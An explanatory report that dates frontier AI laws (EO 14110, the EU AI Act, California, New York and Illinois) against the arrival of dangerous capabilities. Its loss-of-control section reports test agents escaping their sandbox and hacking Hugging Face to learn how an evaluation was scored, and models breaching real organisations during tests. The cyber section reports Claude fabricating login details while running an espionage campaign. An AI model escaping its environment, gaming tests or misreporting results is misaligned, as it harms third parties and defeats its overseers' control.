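# When frontier AI laws took effect relative to the capabilities they targeted

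## The laws, the models and the dates that matter

Frontier AI laws are rules for the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. They address a few extreme dangers, namely help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, and loss of human control over the models. In the United States, the series begins with Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The European Union adopted its AI Act, which contains rules for general-purpose models, in June 2024. California's legislature passed SB 1047 that summer, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a different bill, SB 53, a year later, and New York and Illinois followed with very similar laws.

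Judging whether these rules came too early or too late requires comparing two dates, one from the law and one from the history of the technology. Most of the laws have several possible dates, sometimes more than two years apart.

### Frontier models and training compute

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose models include the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write a contract, debug software and discuss virology, but not programs that only play chess or only read X-rays. Because the frontier moves, a statute needs a threshold that stays fixed long enough for a company to know whether a model is covered. The laws define this threshold differently, but nearly all of them use training compute.

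A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes text and other data. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication of numbers with a movable decimal point. As a rule of thumb, engineers estimate the total by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model trains on, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on seventeen trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or roughly 10^26.

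The threshold of 10^26 operations recurs throughout American frontier law. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) applies its interim reporting conditions to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and to large computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that maximum would need a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of the theoretical maximum, and at a third of it training would take about five weeks.

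The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* shows the same 10^26 threshold in an earlier version of that bill, and SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws also use it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above a threshold ten times lower, 10^25. The state laws are also more explicit about which compute counts. Under SB 53, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, a developer adds the compute of the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (further training by reward) or other material modification. The order's interim condition did not specify this.

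Training compute can be estimated before a model exists. A developer has to book the chips and electricity before training starts, so it knows roughly how large the run will be, and an outsider can check the figure against the hardware and the running time. Regulating models by testing them for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make bioweapons, requires a model to test and tests that everyone trusts. In 2023 the order listed "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" among the things its safety goal still required. Models trained with more compute had also, on the whole, been more capable than their predecessors, so a high compute threshold would tend to pick out the models most likely to do something new, while exempting university groups and small firms that could never pay for such a run.

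Compute is therefore a proxy for capability, and the order's threshold was provisional. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and a threshold of 10^26 operations applied until then. It also set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A single threshold would have missed small, specialised models that bear directly on biological risks.

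### Trigger and target

A law's *trigger* is the measurable condition that brings a developer or model under the law. It stands in for the law's *target*, which is the capability or harm named in the text that the law is meant to address.

Executive Order 14110 had a trigger of 10^26 operations. Its target appears in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition gives three examples:

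- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- evading human control or oversight by deception

The state laws cover similar dangers but set a minimum size for the harm. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than one billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with one of the same classes of weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of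 its developer or user. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeats the definition almost word for word.

Some duties depend on the developer's revenue as well as the model's training compute. In all three states, the heaviest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that passes the compute threshold and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold is still a frontier developer. It must publish a basic transparency report, but it does not have to write and publish a safety framework.

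Training compute is an imperfect measure of the capabilities the law targets. The law might cover a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations that is useless to a would-be poisoner, but miss one trained with a tenth of the threshold that would be a real help. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding on the second possibility, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation may then be needed.

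So the date a model first passed 10^26 operations marks when a law had something to apply to, not when the danger arrived. When the danger arrived also depends on how the target is worded. The executive order refers to non-experts gaining access to weapons, while the New York and Illinois laws refer to "expert-level assistance", and a model could plausibly provide one before the other.

### Four legal dates

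Suppose that a country's parliament approves a Model Safety Act on 1 March 2030. The Act has three clauses:

1. This Act becomes part of the law on 1 April 2030.
2. From 1 April 2031, the developer of a frontier model must publish a plan for preventing its misuse.
3. From 1 April 2032, the AI Inspectorate may demand a developer's records, order changes and impose fines.

*Adoption* is the day lawmakers give a rule final approval or an executive signs it, here 1 March 2030. *Entry into force* is the day the rule becomes part of the law, 1 April 2030, though nobody has to do anything yet. *Application* is the day the duties begin to bind developers, 1 April 2031. From then on, a developer without a plan is breaking the law. *Enforceability* is the day an authority can first demand information, order changes or impose fines, 1 April 2032, twenty-five months after adoption.

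The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. According to the European Commission, the obligations for providers of the most advanced models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce them start on 2 August 2026. In the year between, the Commission's AI Office received information from the companies and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them, but could not fine them.

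American statutes usually use a single phrase, "takes effect", for both entry into force and application, though some duties may start later. The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with the state. The duties to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor start a year later, on 1 January 2028.

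A law's effective date can also change after adoption. New York's RAISE Act was originally to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which would be 19 March 2026 counting from Governor Kathy Hochul's signature on 19 December 2025. The amending act changed the effective date to 1 January 2027. According to BillSponsor's legislative tracking page, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, eight days after that original date.

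Many duties are triggered by an event such as the start of training or deployment, and they apply to a model only if the law is in effect when that event occurs. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) would have imposed duties before a developer began to train a covered model. SB 53 requires its transparency report at or before deployment. California therefore required no such report at the time from a developer that released a frontier model in December 2025, but did require one for a January 2026 release.

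### The rules in order of adoption

The table places SB 1047, which nobody adopted, by the date of its veto.

| Rule | Adoption | Application | Enforceability | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States) | 30 October 2023 | When the Commerce Department required reports | No separate date | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Binding and enforceable |
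| SB 1047 (California) | None; vetoed on 29 September 2024 | None | None | Never became law |
| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | Binding and enforceable |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 19 December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted; duties not yet binding |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and incident reports; 1 January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits | As each duty begins | Enacted; duties not yet binding |

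The executive order fits the scheme worst. It was addressed to federal agencies, so companies had no obligations under it until the Commerce Department used it to require reports. It is also the only rule in the table with an end date. Section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148 revoked it less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. SB 1047 has no legal dates, only a veto on 29 September 2024 (Foley & Lardner, 2024).

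In California, the duties became enforceable when they took effect. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists the duties in effect since 1 January 2026 together with civil penalties, which the state's attorney general enforces. Some provisions start only in 2027, but these are mostly public reports that state bodies must produce.

Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported the December signing of New York's law and its January 2027 start date. By November 2026 the state had opened a registration portal for developers, and on 17 November its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the signing date for the Illinois law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce that law, according to a timeline by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to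 governments.

The table omits Executive Order 14409, from 2026, because its framework is voluntary and so has no date on which a duty to take part begins. The order expands what the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls voluntary oversight of advanced models, but stops short of licensing. According to the Federal Register text, developers may ask the government to determine whether a model is a "covered frontier model", and may give the government access to the model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

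### Measuring a gap

A *gap* is the time between a stated legal date and a stated capability date. It is a *lead* if the law came first and a *lag* if the capability did.

If a developer released the first model able to do the harm that the Model Safety Act was written to prevent on 1 October 2031, the law would have a lead of nineteen months measured from adoption and six months measured from application. Measured from enforceability, it would have a lag of six months, because the Inspectorate cannot demand documents until April 2032. Two critics could therefore use correct dates and still disagree about whether the Act was premature or late.

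The choice between adoption and enforceability dates matters more for some laws than for others. For SB 53, the two dates are about three months apart, so measuring from either gives a similar gap. The Illinois audit duty begins almost eighteen months after the law's signature. For the EU's general-purpose rules, adoption and enforceability are nearly twenty-six months apart, so a capability that appeared in the middle of 2025 would come a year after adoption but a year before enforceability.

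Calling a law "too early" or "too late" means nothing unless the speaker names one legal date and one capability date. Most of the legal dates are published, but capabilities have no official arrival date, so someone has to decide what counts as arrival.

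## When a dangerous capability counts as having arrived

A dangerous capability's arrival could be dated to when a company announces that it is treating a new model as dangerous, when an outside laboratory measures the capability, or when criminals start using it. These dates can be many months apart. The company may make its announcement while its own staff are still unsure whether the model is dangerous, and criminals may already be using the capability before the laboratory measures it, possibly without their victims knowing.

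This gives four tests of arrival:

- *Declaration*: a developer announces that it is treating a model as having reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own rules demand stronger safeguards.
- *Measurement*: an evaluator outside the company tests the model and finds the ability.
- *Use*: somebody applies the ability outside a test, or the model itself exercises it there.
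- *Harm*: a person or organisation outside the company suffers a loss as a result.

The dates that exist for biological weapons fall roughly in that order. But for cyberattacks, use and harm came before OpenAI's first declaration, and the best-known case of loss of control began inside a test.

None of the laws specifies a test for when a dangerous capability has arrived, but their definitions do not require harm to have occurred. The definition in Executive Order 14110 depended on what a model can do, which an evaluator could in principle measure. The New York and Illinois definitions depend on risk, which can exist before anyone has died. A critic who calls these laws premature because no catastrophe has happened is therefore judging rules about risk by whether harm has occurred.

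### Biological weapons

Anthropic assigns each of its Claude models an AI Safety Level under an internal rulebook, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Until the spring of 2025, every Claude model ran under level 2, which included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the company announced level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. These were filters that block a narrow class of weapons-related answers, monitoring for attempts to get around the filters, and more than a hundred security controls against theft of the model's parameters.

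Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether Opus 4's abilities required level 3 protections, and that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model did not need them. Its policy requires the higher level when a model reaches the threshold, and also when the company cannot show that the model is far enough below it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require level 3. Anthropic adopted the protections in May 2025 because it was no longer confident that it could rule the danger out.

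OpenAI made a similar decision two months later. Its rules define "High" capability in biology as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in creating severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published on 17 July, the company had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run code, had reached that level. It applied the High safeguards anyway. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could take a model past it. OpenAI gave the same explanation when it treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

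The test results for ChatGPT agent support more than one arrival date. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, every model in OpenAI's comparison beat the average human score of 40%, including the much older GPT-4o. On questions about repairing faulty laboratory protocols, no model reached the median expert's score of 42%. The capability therefore arrived well before July 2025 if the virology questions set the threshold, but had not yet arrived if the protocol questions do.

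OpenAI also had outsiders test the agent. Eight members of SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found it about as good as its predecessor, o3, on most tasks but better at those that depend on searching the literature. It correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that sort, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other specialists each spent three to five hours with a version of the model that did not refuse requests. They rated its knowledge as close to an expert's, but thought that an inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgment, and that the model's mistakes could delay even a semi-experienced user by months.

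Scores on written questions have kept rising. Anthropic reports that within a year, Claude went from scoring below world-class experts on a virology troubleshooting test to scoring comfortably above them. But in the largest public experiment on whether such knowledge helps beginners at a laboratory bench, it mostly did not.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group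 each participant was in. The LLM group could use Claude Opus 4 from the first day and GPT-5 from 7 August, with the safety filters switched off. Anthropic and OpenAI had already placed these models under their stronger biological safeguards.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Cell culture came closest to a clear result, with 68.8% of the AI group succeeding and 55.3% of the internet group. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI access multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a mild hindrance)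 to 2.62 (more than double). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial is only weak evidence that the declarations of 2025 were early. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but far fewer people finished. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group had four hours of training in how to use the models, and more practised users might have got more out of them. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attempt would be, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

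A later reanalysis further weakens the reassuring reading. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published on 6 November, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI transcripts. In the original coding, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials for the DNA task had chosen the right pieces, but only 12 made the right product, so poor lab technique seemed to be the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people made their last attempt with both the right pieces and the right method. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, which suggests that bad advice from the models accounts for part of the failure.

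The reanalysis also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. If so, the ability to help a novice may have appeared between the summer of 2025 and late 2026 without anyone recording it. This remains conjecture, because the 29 may have been the more capable participants and correct advice does not guarantee a finished product. Only a new laboratory trial with current models could settle the question.

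Specialists also disagree about how much protection inexperience gives. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals should not rely on beginners lacking them. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra stresses that the path from information to attack is long. She adds that nobody can easily test the whole path, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of parts of it. A complete measurement would mean making a weapon, so this test may never give a clear date for when a dangerous biological capability arrived.

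Evidence of use is recent and ambiguous. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. It came out on 10 September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Anthropic found or shut down most of the cases in May 2026. It does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and the same research could serve vaccines or medicines. In one case, Anthropic's filters had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help was mainly clerical. The laws target help with making weapons, so these cases satisfy the use test only if help with dual-use research (research with both peaceful and military applications) counts.

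None of the five ended in a known attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own, though that is a separate danger from a person misusing a model.

Anthropic also distinguished between novices and sophisticated users. Its tests had clearly placed its 2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance for its 2026 models, and it put stronger safeguards on them. Anthropic thus lost confidence that its models were below the threshold for sophisticated users at least several months after it lost confidence about the threshold for novices. The executive order's wording fits the novice threshold, while the state laws' "expert-level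 assistance" could fit either.

### Cyberattack

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be an espionage campaign, now known as GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They broke into a small number of them and took private data.

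Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not exist, or presented public information as secret, so its operators could not leave it unattended.

For those targets, the campaign satisfies both the use test and the harm test. It less clearly fits the wording of the state laws, which refer to a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. People chose the victims and reviewed the model's work at several points, and lawyers could argue over whether that was meaningful oversight. The public account also does not describe losses anywhere near one billion dollars.

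Until February 2026, OpenAI had not declared any of its models dangerous in cybersecurity. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent below High in that field, about level with o3, and no model it tested could complete a simulated attack on an online retailer's network unaided. It later kept GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for writing software, below High as well, but planned as though each new model might reach that level. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first launch that the company treated as High in cybersecurity, on 5 February 2026.

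As in biology, this was a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the new model could fully automate cyberattacks. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, was less cautious, writing that it was the first OpenAI model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A reader would conclude from his post that the model had reached the threshold, but from the company's announcement only that it might have.

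OpenAI's declaration came almost five months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. That does not prove that OpenAI was slow, because the attackers used another company's model. OpenAI's earlier models may have been weaker at this work, or its threshold may be higher than the level of capability the attackers needed. But the campaign does show that AI models were useful for serious intrusions before February 2026.

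An independent measurement followed in April 2026 from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on 7 April, was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On short expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

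The simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and little defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but they could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete the attack on a second simulated network.

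The result was out of date within weeks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the AI Security Institute, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step range in 6 of 10 attempts and the second range in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first range in 3 of 10. Both versions of Mythos Preview have the same name, so dating the capability by product launches would miss the improvement. The institute let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a tester with more money to spend might have recorded a first completion earlier.

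On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the level above High. It had given its first High rating in the field about seven months earlier.

Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the methods of the 2025 espionage campaign. The victims included Ukrainian and other European government bodies, an airline, a technology provider, and a software company through which the attackers took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The attackers used ordinary Claude models, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. So when harm arrives depends on how widely available capable models are and how quickly attackers learn to use them, as well as on what the best model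 can do.

### Loss of control

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents, models that use software tools to pursue a task over many steps. The test environment should have been sealed off, but the agents got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that nobody had told the agents to connect to the internet. The agents had reduced safeguards because they were being tested, and OpenAI said they were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the evaluation.

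OpenAI's August technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a brief independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their aim seemed to be to learn how the scoring worked rather than to steal the answers, but in either case they attacked a real company in pursuit of a test score.

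The known victim was Hugging Face, where the intrusion reached data processing systems. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during evaluations, in incidents going back to April. Anthropic attributed these breaches to misconfigured tests. That makes them weaker evidence that the models evaded anyone's control, because a model in a misconfigured test may attack a real company while doing roughly what its testers asked.

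The declaration test gives no date here, because OpenAI rates biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement in its system cards, but doesn't rate escape from human control separately. The outside investigation came after the damage. The remaining tests are use and harm, which happened at the same time, though "use" fits poorly because no person set out to do this.

The Hugging Face attack only partly fits the danger that the laws describe. The agents evaded their developer's control in the plain sense of New York's words. The executive order's example also required deception, which an escape from a test environment need not involve. Based on what has been made public, the attack also fell far short of the death toll or property damage in the state definitions. On a cautious reading, the ability to get out of control and do some damage had arrived by July 2026, but whether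 the same ability could cause a catastrophe remains an open question.

The agents had reduced safeguards, which makes the attack harder to interpret. It is still relevant to the laws, because they target frontier models and their developers, and a developer's own testing is one of the places where a model is most capable and least restrained. One could object that the public never had access to agents in this condition, so the attack reveals little about the products customers use. That objection matters more for predicting how often such events will happen than for dating the first one.

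*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that hypothetical risks became documented concerns in the year after SB 53 passed. It gives unauthorised access to outside databases as one example.

### AI research automation

Developers also watch for models that can do AI research, since such models could bring about all the other dangers sooner. The definitions in the executive order and the New York and Illinois laws do not list this ability separately, but OpenAI rates it as "AI self-improvement". In February 2026 OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex did not reach High in that category.

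The companies have since made larger claims. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Anthropic reported the same month, based on an assessment by its own models, that Claude had "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, with people supervising. Neither claim is a declaration that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and no company is publicly known to have made one for AI research. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim, because the work happens inside the companies.

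### Early ratings and late discoveries

The companies that build the models also write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has reached them. Their levels are not equivalent, since Anthropic's level 3 is a set of protections, while OpenAI's High is a capability rating that triggers protections. Nobody outside the companies has to agree with how they classify a model. The date on which a company declares that a model has reached a level therefore depends on that company's definitions and how cautious it is.

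Some developers never declare whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing the safeguards was cheap and easy. Dating a capability's arrival only by companies' ratings of their own models could miss a dangerous model that another developer released without comment.

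Precautionary ratings tend to date a capability's arrival too early because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic explained that launching Opus 4 under level 3 let it develop and refine the protections before it needed them. That is sensible engineering, but it makes the date of the rating a poor guide to when the capability arrived. Nobody knows how early the ratings were. They may not have been early at all, since OpenAI regards its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and better prompting or further training could reveal more. A High rating also brings expense and restrictions, so a company in a close race might be tempted to delay it.

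Dates based on measurement or disclosure tend to be later than a capability's actual arrival. The novice trial ended in August 2025, its results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis followed in November, when the models were more than a year old. Anthropic took about eight weeks to tell the public about the espionage campaign, and it disclosed its own testing incidents on 30 July, more than three months after the earliest one. Outside evaluators also have to wait until both the model and the test exist.

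These errors are still useful because their directions are known. Confirmed use or a successful measurement sets a latest possible date for a capability's arrival. For example, models able to carry out most of an intrusion must have existed by mid-September 2025, regardless of what any company had declared. A precautionary rating sets no firm limit on either side, but it shows when a well-informed developer first thought arrival plausible enough to justify precautions. For biology, the public record has precautionary ratings but no confirmed date to compare them with.

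The table lists the day on which each event happened separately from the day on which the public could first learn of it.

| When it happened | When it became public | Event | Target | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Same day | Anthropic applies level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Declaration, as a precaution |
| 17 July 2025 | Same day | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | Biology | Declaration, as a precaution |
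| June–August 2025 | 18 February 2026 | Trial with 153 novices finds no significant benefit from AI | Biology | Measurement, not met |
| Mid-September 2025 (detection) | 13 November 2025 | GTG-1002 espionage campaign breaches a few of about thirty targets | Cyberattack | Use and harm |
| 5 February 2026 | Same day | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High | Cyberattack | Declaration, as a precaution |
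| 5 February 2026 | Same day | OpenAI rates GPT-5.3-Codex below High on self-improvement | AI research | Declaration, not met |
| April 2026 | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finishes the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts | Cyberattack | Measurement |
| From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic models breach three organisations during misconfigured tests | Loss of control | Use and harm, on a broad reading |
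| Mostly May 2026 | 10 September 2026 | Scientists use Claude for research that could support weapons | Biology | Use, on a broad reading |
| 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 | OpenAI agents under test break into Hugging Face | Loss of control | Use and harm |
| 1 September 2026 | Same day | OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as Critical | Cyberattack | Declaration |

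## Executive Order 14110: reporting duties that ended in January 2025

For a little less than a year, Executive Order 14110 required frontier developers in the United States to give the federal government information about their most powerful models. The order did not require them to get permission to train or release a model. The Commerce Department sent its first compulsory questions on 26 January 2024, and President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

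### What developers had to report

The order's duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". The full text, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines these as models that are trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also have dangerous abilities of the kind the order lists, or be easy to modify so that they have them.

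A model can meet the definition even if it has safeguards. For example, a chatbot that refuses every question about nerve agents still meets it if the model would answer them well without the refusals.

The order covered companies that were developing a *potential* dual-use foundation model or showed an intent to do so. The interim compute thresholds, 10^26 operations or 10^23 for biological models, decided which models counted. The companies had to report on three subjects:

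- training under way or planned, including the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company protected them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour, and what the company did in response

Anyone who acquired or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models on it.

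The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-teaming. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, using software to influence real or virtual events, and models copying themselves. The interim wording did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had never tested its model for help with bioweapons had no result to report.

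### What bound at once and what needed a rule

The reporting duties rested on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers to ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. These include obtaining information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", so the Commerce Department could begin with a questionnaire without first writing a regulation.

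The order gave the department 90 days, until 28 January 2024. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey two days before that deadline, according to the department's notice in the Federal Register (2024). The survey went to companies the bureau had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models.

The order's provisions on cloud computing concerned foreigners who rent American servers, and they told the department only to propose regulations. A proposed regulation isn't binding, and the agency normally has to invite comments, consider them and publish a final version before anyone has to comply.

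| Duty | Who would carry it out | Deadline for the Commerce Department | Needed a new regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on training, security and red-team results | Developers | 90 days to require it | No |
| Report large computing clusters | Anyone acquiring or owning one | 90 days to require it | No |
| Report foreign customers who train large models | American cloud providers | 90 days to propose it | Yes |
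| Make foreign resellers verify their customers' identity | American cloud providers | 180 days to propose it | Yes |

### The proposed reporting rule

The survey was a single round of questions, but the order called for information "on an ongoing basis". On 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require quarterly reports.

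A company that planned in April to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations in August would have had to notify the bureau by email by 15 April. The notice would have had to cover everything above the threshold that the company planned to do before 15 October. The bureau would then have sent questions about training, security and test results, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days, well before the run began. A company with no further activity to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

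The proposal also refined the order's reporting criteria. It defined training to include later fine-tuning and specified how to count operations, so that two companies with identical runs would not report figures that differed by a factor of two. For clusters, it dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It excluded models trained on biological data, which the department planned to cover in a separate survey.

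Comments closed on 11 October 2024, 101 days before the revocation. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as not finalised in mid-November. The department does not appear to have issued a final version in the remaining nine weeks. The proposal cited Order 14110 as part of its legal authority, so the revocation removed part of its legal basis as well as the instruction to write it.

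### Who filed, and whether any model crossed the threshold

The September notice shows that companies did file reports. It says the bureau had collected information through the survey and sets out what companies that had "already submitted complete information" would need to do next, but it does not name or count those companies. The Defense Production Act keeps such answers confidential unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot check how complete or useful the reports were.

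The only public figure is the bureau's estimate that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. The bureau gave this range eight months after its own compulsory survey, so it either did not know whether any company qualified or preferred not to reveal it. Filing a response does not prove that a company had crossed the threshold, because the survey also went to companies that were only planning a model.

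Probably no model on the market met the reporting threshold when Biden signed the order. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power used to train AI models, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The Federal Register notice states that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" in September 2024, but it cites Epoch's tracking for this claim, so it is not independent confirmation.

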